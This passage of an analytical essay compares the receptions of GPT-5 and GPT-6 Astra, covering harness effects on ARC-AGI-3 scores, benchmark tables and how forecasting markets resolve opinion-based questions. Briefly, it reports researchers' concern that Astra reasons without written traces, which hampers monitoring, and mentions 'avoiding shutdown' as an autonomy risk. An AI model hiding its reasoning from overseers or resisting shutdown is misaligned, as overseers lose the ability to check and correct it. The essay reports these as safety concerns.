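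ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but said in the same statement that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The two positions are compatible, just as a GPT-5-level leap in Marcus's sense would not have required AGI.

### Two scores on one test

ARC Prize based its judgment on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to reach the goal. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public to check that people could solve every game and to find out how many moves they needed.

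A language model plays a game through software called a harness, which sends it the state of the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses that differ in what the model retains between turns. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra retains only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

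ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's performance more than reasoning effort did. Astra did much better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. This is probably because Astra spends much of its effort in the Standard harness working out again what it had already understood.

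Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. A customer can use the 99.9% to estimate how well Astra will do on such games in OpenAI's own software. Comparing Astra with earlier models requires testing them under the same conditions, and the most widely repeated comparison did not do that. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its score with the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch report repeated the comparison without mentioning this.

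OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered. Five weeks before the launch, it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which showed Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. A commenter on Hacker News quoted an estimate that Sol would score about 30% with the settings that OpenAI used for Astra. The size of the step therefore depends on the pairing:

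| Comparison | Earlier model | Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol with Standard, Astra with Provider Adapter | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92 |
| Sol and Astra, both with OpenAI's settings | about 30% | 99.9% | about 70 |
| Sol and Astra, both with Standard | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Astra, both with Standard | 30.2% | 62.7% | 33 |

The last row is the fairest measure of progress in the field, because it compares Astra with the best earlier result from any company. The gain is about a third of that in the first row, but it still multiplies the odds of success by almost four, on a test where the best models had scored below 1% six months earlier. The test's creator, François Chollet, said Astra had saturated it about twice as fast as he expected, according to AINews, a newsletter that collects social media posts about AI.

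Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also questions the score. It objects that rival developers can't use the Provider Adapter, and it cites a Fortune report that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% before the published version gave 99.9%. The change may have an innocent explanation. In ARC Prize's results, 98.6% is the score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the score at high effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best result at any effort. Choosing the best of six runs inflates a score slightly, but here all six were above 96%. The objection about rivals is stronger, because a fair comparison would run Claude and Gemini models with their own companies' memory features.

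ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most problems in working life. Within those limits, Astra learned efficiently. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average.

### Where Astra barely improved

Other tests gave a less dramatic picture. The launch table in OpenAI's announcement of Astra includes results on which the new model was only slightly ahead, or behind:

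| Test | Astra | Best other model in the table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 64.6% | 52.6% | +12.0 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 41.4% | 31.4% | +10.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% | +9.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 96.0% | 95.3% | +0.7 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1% | 73.8% | +0.3 |
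| Artificial Analysis index | 61.2 | 65.7 | –4.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | 57.2% | 65.0% | –7.8 |

The small lead on GPQA may be a ceiling effect, since all the best models score about 95%, but that can't explain the three rows below it. The most awkward result for OpenAI is on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. Astra was level there with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 60.9. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse than Sol on its version of GDPval, a test of real workplace tasks, and on tests of customer service and scientific programming. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI had left GDPval out of its launch material.

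Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sol. On the Artificial Analysis index, it uses about 10% fewer tokens and costs about 75% more per task for the same score. On programming tasks, it uses about a third as many tokens as Sol, and OpenAI claims a saving of about 57% per completed task. A company that mostly writes software could therefore reasonably call Astra a large advance, while one that uses AI for general office work might see a price rise.

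Reviewers who used Astra were mostly positive, with reservations. Latent Space, which had early access, described it running twenty to fifty copies of itself in parallel and doing the work of a junior engineer for about $100 over two days. *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* praised its writing, designs and computer use, but found that Claude Fable 5.1 built better complicated apps. Neither team was a random sample of users, though the second review is harder to dismiss as promotion because it recommends keeping a competitor's product.

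The strongest criticism in AINews' collection was about safety. Several researchers worried that Astra can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to check what the model is doing. According to posts that quoted OpenAI's safety documents, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could do 31-minute tasks without written reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, an increase of about three doublings. These researchers' reactions would be counted as unfavourable, but their worry depends on Astra being a big step up in ability.

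Later assessments have not settled the matter. After OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Live Science gave as much space to the flat Artificial Analysis score as to the records. METR found in November that Astra could complete tasks of about a working week, a strong result in its favour, but OpenAI had already replaced the model. Artificial Analysis now lists Astra as deprecated and gives it 57 on a newer version of its index, so most people who form an opinion today will be judging GPT-6.2 Astra.

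### How large each step was

The ECI allows a fairer comparison of the two launches because neither OpenAI nor its critics choose the weights. Epoch AI's scores for Astra have varied. According to AINews, Epoch AI announced a record of 169 on launch day, against a previous best of 163. Jaeho Lee gives 166, which is 3.5 points above Claude Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's September table. The table below uses the lower figure.

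| Compared with | GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-6 Astra (about 166) |
|---|---|---|
| The previous whole number | +24 over GPT-4 | +16 over GPT-5 |
| OpenAI's previous flagship | +3 over o3 | +5 over GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The previous record | +2.5 over o3-pro | +3.5 over Claude Fable 5 |

On these figures, the two models raised the record by similar amounts. But on the launch-day figures, Astra raised it by 6 points, more than twice GPT-5's gain. Claude Fable 5.1 came out just before Astra, and if it had already raised the record, Astra's gain would be smaller than either estimate.

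The index formula converts these differences into benchmark scores. If the previous record holder scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a model 2.5 points better on the index would score 62%, one 3.5 points better would score 67%, and one 6 points better would score 77%. Astra's advantage over GPT-5 in this comparison is therefore somewhere between slight and substantial, but much smaller than the difference between "meh" and a new era.

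Astra's gain also came over a longer period. GPT-5 came out 58 days after o3-pro, and at Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, the record should rise by 2.2 points in that time. Astra came out 86 days after Claude Fable 5, so the expected rise was 3.3 points. By this calculation, GPT-5 was 0.3 points above the trend, and Astra was 0.2 points above it on the lower figure and 2.7 on the higher one. Epoch AI considered even the launch-day score to be within the uncertainty of its trend.

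### Why the verdicts differed

OpenAI promoted both models heavily, so marketing can't explain the contrast. If promoting GPT-5 with a Death Star and talk of a PhD-level expert set people up for disappointment, talk of the "AGI era" should have done so even more. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, expected this problem but was impressed by Astra anyway. He joked that its one flaw was being too good on paper, because no model could do enough in the real world to match such results.

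People's expectations of the model itself seem to matter more than the advertising. Of the two forecasts that can be compared with results, Wildeford's for GPT-5 on METR's tasks was slightly too high, and Chollet's for ARC-AGI-3 was too cautious by about half a year. The forecasters and tests differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits how OpenAI prepared the public. Before GPT-5, people had a number, a rumour and a picture to go on. Before Astra, OpenAI had spent weeks showing the model's results in mathematics and explaining why its hacking skills required stronger safeguards, so people's expectations were partly based on real results.

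The choice of comparison model explains much of GPT-5's reception but much less of Astra's. Experts compared GPT-5 with o3 or Grok 4 and saw about 3 points of progress, although it was 24 points ahead of GPT-4. People compared Astra with recent models too, and it scored no higher than its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index. If reviewers had judged Astra only by its gain over the last model, those who trusted that index should have been unimpressed, and those who trusted the ECI should have been more impressed than they were by GPT-5, but neither group would have been likely to talk of a new generation.

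The evidence fits better with the idea that visible feats impress people. GPT-5 had no result that set it far apart from its rivals. Astra doubled the record on ARC-AGI-3, even under equal conditions. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, down from the previous best bound of 240. The strongest praise in AINews' collection was for feats of this kind, such as operating a computer, building games and 3D scenes, and formal mathematics, while doubters pointed to broad averages and costs. Earlier launches follow the same pattern. o3 impressed people in December 2024 with one exceptional result on an older ARC-AGI test. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in OpenAI's table, but users found the gains hard to notice, and many were disappointed.

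A spectacular result on one test is weak evidence of a broad advance. A model that goes from 30% to 63% on a new benchmark attracts more attention than one that gains five points on each of twenty familiar ones, even if the second model is more useful to more people. Astra's achievements are real and span several fields, but the Artificial Analysis results show that it did not improve at everything.

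Of the possible explanations for the different receptions, access is the hardest to separate from the models' feats. OpenAI gave GPT-5 to everyone at once, so millions of people could look for mistakes on the first day. It first released Astra to a limited set of organizations, and paying users complained that well-known testers had it while they waited. Altman apologized for a "messy rollout", according to a Verge article quoted in ludditus's *GPT-6 Astra and the AGI*. Nine hours after the launch, OpenAI's announcement had 36 million views and 164,000 likes, most of them presumably from people who had not used the model. The public also couldn't try the version of o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024. In both launches that impressed people, the first verdicts were based on benchmark results and the opinions of selected testers, and ordinary users had no chance to post embarrassing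 failures.

Restricted access probably made the first day's reaction to Astra warmer, but it can't account for the results on ARC Prize's games, because ARC Prize ran those tests itself. If limited access had been the main reason for Astra's welcome, opinion should have soured once ordinary users got the model, and the evidence on that is mixed. In late November, no OpenAI model was among the top fifteen in the Arena's votes on everyday prompts, which suggests that the public did not find its answers unusually good. But those votes are a poor guide to a model's wider reception. According to Wildeford, Arena voters put GPT-5 narrowly in first place at its launch, while experts were calling it "meh". Quick chats also don't test Astra's longest tasks or hardest proofs.

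## Forecasting a question that opinion will settle

On 5 January 2025, a few days after Marcus published his list, Metaculus opened a forecasting question based on the last item. It asked whether anyone would release a "GPT-5 level" model, "as judged by community consensus", by the end of 2025. A Yes would count against Marcus. The question was scheduled to close on 1 January 2026 and resolve the next day.

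The Metaculus question's title is as vague as Marcus was about who would judge the outcome. Searches turned up neither more detailed rules nor a record of how Metaculus resolved the question.

The question began without any forecasts. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, a page that collects thirteen questions based on his predictions, showed a 75% chance of Yes in October 2025, two months after GPT-5's launch, and the same figure in November. The forecast by 393 people on whether OpenAI would announce a model called GPT-5 that year had ended at practically 100%, according to Metaculus. By October, forecasters could use GPT-5 and read its scores, and any better model released before New Year could only make Yes more likely. The remaining 25% was therefore mostly doubt about how the question would be judged rather than about the technology. It may have reflected the views of very few people,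 since the series had only one follower.

### Who graded the forecast

When Marcus made his predictions for 2026, he reviewed those for 2025 and counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence ones as correct. That count leaves out six medium-confidence and two low-confidence predictions, so he did not grade the GPT-5 forecast. He called GPT-5 "underwhelming" in the same review, and would presumably have marked that forecast correct.

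Marcus wrote that there "could continue to be no" GPT-5-level model. This prediction is hard to mark wrong, because a claim about what could happen is compatible with almost any outcome. A reader of his newsletter rewrote his predictions as an AI optimist might have put them, with "real potential" for a GPT-5-level model. Both versions fit a year with or without such a model.

If Marcus had given a probability, his forecast could have been scored, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower is better. Suppose "low confidence" meant a 55% chance of no GPT-5-level model. Marcus would score 0.45², or 0.20, if he was right and 0.55², or 0.30, if he was wrong. Both are close to the 0.25 that someone who said 50% would score either way, so even an undisputed ruling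 would have been weak evidence about his skill as a forecaster.

Independent graders have mostly not graded the GPT-5 forecast. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that grades public forecasts, marks as correct Marcus's prediction that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. It doesn't grade the GPT-5 forecast, which may be because the compiler prefers specific predictions.

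On Manifold, a prediction market where people bet mainly with play money, the user who writes a question usually decides the outcome. The creator of *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* found Marcus's own rulings on his 2024 forecasts "somewhat debatable", so planned to resolve the new ones by "general consensus". The creator admitted that this was not well defined and promised not to bet.

### Splitting the probability in two

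A question settled by opinion can come out Yes in two ways. Either the leap happens and people recognise it, or it doesn't happen and people think it did. The chance of Yes is the sum:

P(Yes) = P(leap) × P(judged a leap, if it is one) + P(no leap) × P(judged a leap, if it is not one)

To use the formula, a forecaster needs a definition of "leap" that doesn't depend on the verdict, such as a gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If a leap is defined as whatever the community calls one, the forecaster can't estimate the chance of a leap separately from the chance of the verdict.

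As an illustration, suppose the chance of a leap is 0.5. If it happens, the chance that the judges recognise it is 0.7. If it doesn't, there is still a 0.15 chance that they see one, perhaps because of a famous name or a spectacular demonstration. Then:

P(Yes) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.35 + 0.075 = 0.425

Now suppose the forecaster learns for certain that the leap will happen. The chance of Yes rises only to 0.7. Even then, the expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

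Knowing that there will be no leap helps more in this example, because it lowers the forecast to 0.15 and the expected score to about 0.13. A forecaster who always knew in advance whether the leap would happen would score 0.17 on average, compared with 0.24 for one who always said 0.425. Complete knowledge of the models therefore removes less than a third of the expected error, and the rest comes from uncertainty about how the judges will decide.

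Given the same numbers, a forecaster who spends nearly all their research time on scaling trends and very little on the resolution rules is probably dividing it badly. Raising the chance of a leap from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 5.5 percentage points to the chance of Yes. If the chance that judges recognise a leap falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the chance of Yes drops by 10 points.

Sites can also annul a question if its terms turn out not to fit events, and an annulled question doesn't count towards anyone's score. If the chances are 42.5% for Yes, 37.5% for No and 20% for annulment, the right forecast for Yes is 0.425/0.8, or about 53%, because only Yes and No rulings are scored.

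Metaculus's 75% could have come from different beliefs, and the number alone doesn't show which. In October 2025, a forecaster might have seen a 60% chance that whoever resolved the question would simply go by the name GPT-5, and given Yes a 37.5% chance if the resolver looked at opinions instead. The total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375, which is 75%. Another forecaster could reach the same figure by being fairly confident that most people considered GPT-5 a leap.

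Estimating how judges will behave is harder than making up numbers for an example. GPT-5 was far above GPT-4 on the index, yet according to Peter Wildeford's *GPT-5*, the experts he trusted saw an incremental improvement. That one case suggests 0.7 might be too high for a panel of experts, though it might be too low for casual users, who were further from the frontier before the launch.

### The rules that markets have used

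Question writers have tried several ways to avoid relying on consensus. The easiest rule to apply is to go by a model's official name. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, has a standard contract for model releases, *MODELRELEASE*, which uses the company that makes the model as the source for the ruling. A release to some paying members counts, but a closed beta doesn't. Under these terms, o3 would not have counted as released in December 2024, when OpenAI was offering it only to safety researchers. Traders could have argued about whether GPT-6 Astra counted as released on its first day, because its release to a limited set of organisations might be either a closed beta or a release to paying members.

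A name rule can also make a question far broader than its title suggests. *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?* resolves by the name OpenAI gives the model, so an update called GPT-5.3 would count even if it were too small an improvement on GPT-5.2 to be called a leap.

Other writers require people to recognise the model as GPT-4's successor. One market asked whether OpenAI's next major language model would exceed 74% on the science test GPQA. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy* accepts a model as "next major" if it meets any one of three tests:

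- OpenAI's staff consistently call it GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.
- A credible source estimates that its training took more than 10^26 FLOP.
- More than 70% of the creator's Twitter followers consider it GPT-4's successor, if the creator holds a poll.

These rules look careful, but the market's resolution is puzzling. GPT-4.5 met the first test in February 2025, but it scored 71.4% on GPQA in OpenAI's launch table, below the threshold. Read literally, the rules point to No, unless an earlier model had already met one of the other tests. A trader had asked whether o1 qualified, but no answer is recorded. The market resolved Yes on 28 August, after another trader pointed to GPT-5's performance. Most people would probably agree that the question was about GPT-5, but a forecaster who had read the rules closely and bet on No would have lost.

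A benchmark average seems to avoid such judgements. The creator of Manifold's *What will the aggregate improvement of GPT5 be over GPT4* planned to take the five benchmarks that "smart people I know" considered most important, divide GPT-5's score on each by GPT-4's, and average the ratios as percentages. An average of 100 would mean no improvement, and the market capped the answer at 300.

Under this rule, the result depends almost entirely on which benchmarks are chosen. On HumanEval, GPT-5's 93.4% is 1.39 times GPT-4's 67%, so five tests with that ratio would give 139. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5's 65% is 23 times GPT-4 Turbo's 2.8%, a large ratio because the older model scored close to zero. If SWE-bench Verified were one of the five tests, the average would be about 544 even if GPT-5 only equalled GPT-4 on the other four, and the market would resolve at its cap of 300.

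Epoch AI could look back and choose tests that the field had cited widely between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but a question writer can't know which tests people will be citing in a year.

Some question creators use their own judgement instead of measurements. In Manifold's *Will there be an AI language model that strongly surpasses ChatGPT*, 333 traders bet on whether a competitor would be strongly ahead of OpenAI at the end of 2025. The page lists eleven updates to the rules between 27 November and 31 December, most of them made after traders asked what "strongly" meant. The creator replied that there was no specific metric.

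The updates also changed how a close race would be decided. At first, popularity was to settle any dispute over which model was more powerful, which favoured OpenAI because the creator put ChatGPT's market share at about 80%. On 11 December, the creator said that if GPT-5.2 led by so little that nobody could tell which model was better, the answer would probably still be Yes, against OpenAI. The market, whose method one trader had described as "vibes the whole way down", resolved Yes on 1 January.

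The creator said on 27 November, five weeks before the ruling, that they were leaning towards Yes. Forecasters could not have learned this from any benchmark. When opinion will settle a question, the resolver's earlier rulings and remarks are often the best evidence available.

When one person decides how a question resolves, a default for doubtful cases makes the ruling more predictable. Manifold's *Will GPT5 show clear signs of diminishing returns?* resolves No if the signs are ambiguous, but that still left room to argue about what counts as diminishing returns. Its creator explained in the comments that the answer would be Yes if the usual scaling laws continued to hold, since those laws already imply that equal improvements cost more and more. That makes Yes likely almost regardless of what GPT-5 could do, but the market stood at 41% in May 2025. Some traders may have been betting on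 how impressive GPT-5 would be, while the clarified rule was largely about its cost.

Another approach is to let a named person decide. A set of markets on predictions by the *Forbes* columnist Rob Toews, including Manifold's *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*, resolves according to what he later writes about them. The creator felt free to bet because Toews decides the outcome. There will be a definite answer, but Toews will be judging his own predictions.

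One Manifold market measures opinion indirectly, by comparing the odds of human-level AI by the end of 2029 before GPT-5's release and a month after it. It takes those odds from another popular market and counts a rise as Yes. But prices respond to how surprising an advance is rather than how large it is, so the odds might not have moved if traders had expected a huge leap and got one.

### Ten verdicts on 2025

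The table applies these rules, and two based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to Marcus's year. The threshold of 150 for the benchmark average is only an illustration, because the market that inspired the rule had none.

| Rule | What happened in 2025 | Was there a GPT-5-level model? |
|---|---|---|
| The official name | OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August | Yes |
| Recognition as GPT-4's successor | Supporters and critics both treated GPT-5 as the successor | Yes |
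| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | A rough estimate puts GPT-4.5 at three to six times that | Probably yes |
| Training compute 100 times GPT-4's | GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much, and GPT-5 probably less than GPT-4.5 | Probably no |
| A benchmark average of at least 150 | 139 with five tests like HumanEval, 300 with SWE-bench Verified among the five | Depends on the tests |
| An index score 24 points above GPT-4's | The best model ended the year 29 points above | Yes |
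| An index gain of 24 points within the year | The best score rose by 12 points | No |
| A poll in which over 70% agree | Nobody is known to have held one | No answer |
| The creator's judgement, with doubtful cases counted as No | Reviewers disagreed about GPT-5 | Probably no |
| Marcus as the named judge | He called GPT-5 underwhelming | No |

For the same year, four of the ten rules point to Yes, four point to No, and two give no clear answer. The two compute rules give different answers because their thresholds differ. The two index rules do so because one uses the index's level and the other uses its gain over the year.

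The Yes answer based on the index level also benefits from hindsight. If a GPT-5-level model is one that scores as high as GPT-5, then GPT-5 passes automatically. A forecaster in January 2025 would have needed some other threshold, and choosing 20 points or 30 could have changed how close the result was.

A rule should be precise, so that everyone can tell what the answer is, and relevant, so that the answer is about what people wanted to know. A rule based on the official name is very precise but has little relevance, since OpenAI could have used the name for a weaker model. A vague appeal to consensus is closer to what people wanted to know, but they could disagree about whether there is a consensus.

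A less precise rule for settling the question can give better information than a more precise one. In an invented example, a name rule agrees with the truth about a leap in 60% of cases, and nobody ever misapplies it. A panel of experts agrees with the truth in 80% of cases, but confusion over the rules reverses one in ten of its verdicts. The panel's published answer is then right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 of cases, or 74%. If confusion reversed four in ten verdicts, the panel would be right only 56% of the time, less often than the name rule.

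### What forecasters can do with a measurable question

A survey from the same year shows how well people can forecast when the rules are clear. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, wrote the questions, and Marcus recommended them in the post with his own predictions. Epoch AI later analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, whom AI Digest had recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. They expected fast progress, and half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

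| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain as a share of the real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

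The starting scores include o3's December 2024 results where available. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert's result.

Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall at predicting twelve months ahead.

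Even these questions depended partly on people's decisions. Many forecasters guessed too low on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the median forecaster's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Mistakes like these are far smaller than the gap between a Yes and a No, and other people can check them.

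The survey also included questions that a company's own judgement would settle. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and forecasters estimated the chance that each rating would go up in 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (the ability to act independently, for example by avoiding shutdown) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove that a company's ratings are harder to predict than benchmark scores, but forecasters had to predict both the technology and how OpenAI would report it.

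A forecasting question that relies on a company's classification can also become impossible to resolve if the company drops that classification during the year. The median forecaster gave a fourth rating, for persuasion, a 40% chance of rising, but OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April and the question ended without an answer.

Forecasters were also further off about AI's effects outside the laboratory. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Vague wording can't explain the revenue miss, because revenue is as easy to define as a benchmark score. Epoch AI's main explanation is that revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many forecasters had assumed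 it would double or triple.

For a GPT-5-level leap, the survey suggests that people could forecast the year's scores reasonably well if they had a list of tests, but it offers little reason to think they could forecast whether a community would be impressed.

### A wording for a future question

A better version of Marcus's question would keep opinion as the judge, because opinion is what he asked about, but would decide beforehand whose opinion counts and how to collect it. For 2027 it could read:

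> Will most AI researchers and most paying users judge that the best AI model released in 2027 improves on the best model of 2026 as much and as broadly as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4?

The rules would need to settle the following points before the year begins:

- Models: The old model is the one with the highest index score on 31 December 2026. The new model is the one with the highest score among those that companies release to the public in 2027. Paid access counts as public, but a closed test doesn't.
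- Judges: The organiser draws 400 names at random from the authors at two large AI conferences and another 400 from a survey company's list of people who pay for an AI service.
- Comparison: In February 2028, the judges see answers to the same prompts from GPT-4, GPT-5, the old model and the new one, without the models' names. The prompts cover mathematics and science, programming, writing, factual research, office work and computer use. For each field, the judges say whether the step from the old model to the new one is at least as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.
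- Threshold: The answer is Yes if at least 60% of the judges in each group say so in at least five of the six fields. Any other result is No.
- Missing replies: If fewer than 200 people in either group reply, the organiser annuls the question.
- Date: The organiser publishes the result by 31 March 2028.

The 60% threshold leaves room for sampling error. With 200 replies the margin is about 7 points either way, so a result of 60% would normally mean that more than half of the whole group agreed. The threshold wouldn't correct for people who decline to answer, so the organiser should pay the judges to get more replies. Requiring five fields out of six gives "across the board" a definite meaning and allows one to lag. Holding the survey in February gives judges at least a month with any model released in December.

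This design has practical weaknesses. Judges can't assess a long proof or a large program in a few minutes, so the organiser would have to tell them whether experts had found the proof valid and whether the program ran. Companies also withdraw old models. If GPT-4 is no longer available, an open model with nearly the same index score could replace it, although it might be better in some fields and worse in others.

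A second question should ask only whether the best index score will rise by at least 24 points during 2027, using one edition of the index throughout. Forecasters would then estimate the technical gain separately from the judges' verdict. If they gave the index question 30% and the opinion question 60%, they would have to believe that judges would often accept a smaller gain as a GPT-5-sized leap, and they could be asked why.

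The organiser could also test the panel before the first forecast by showing the judges pairs of older models with known index scores. Some pairs would be 24 points apart and others much closer. The rates at which the judges see a leap in each group would replace the invented 0.7 and 0.15.
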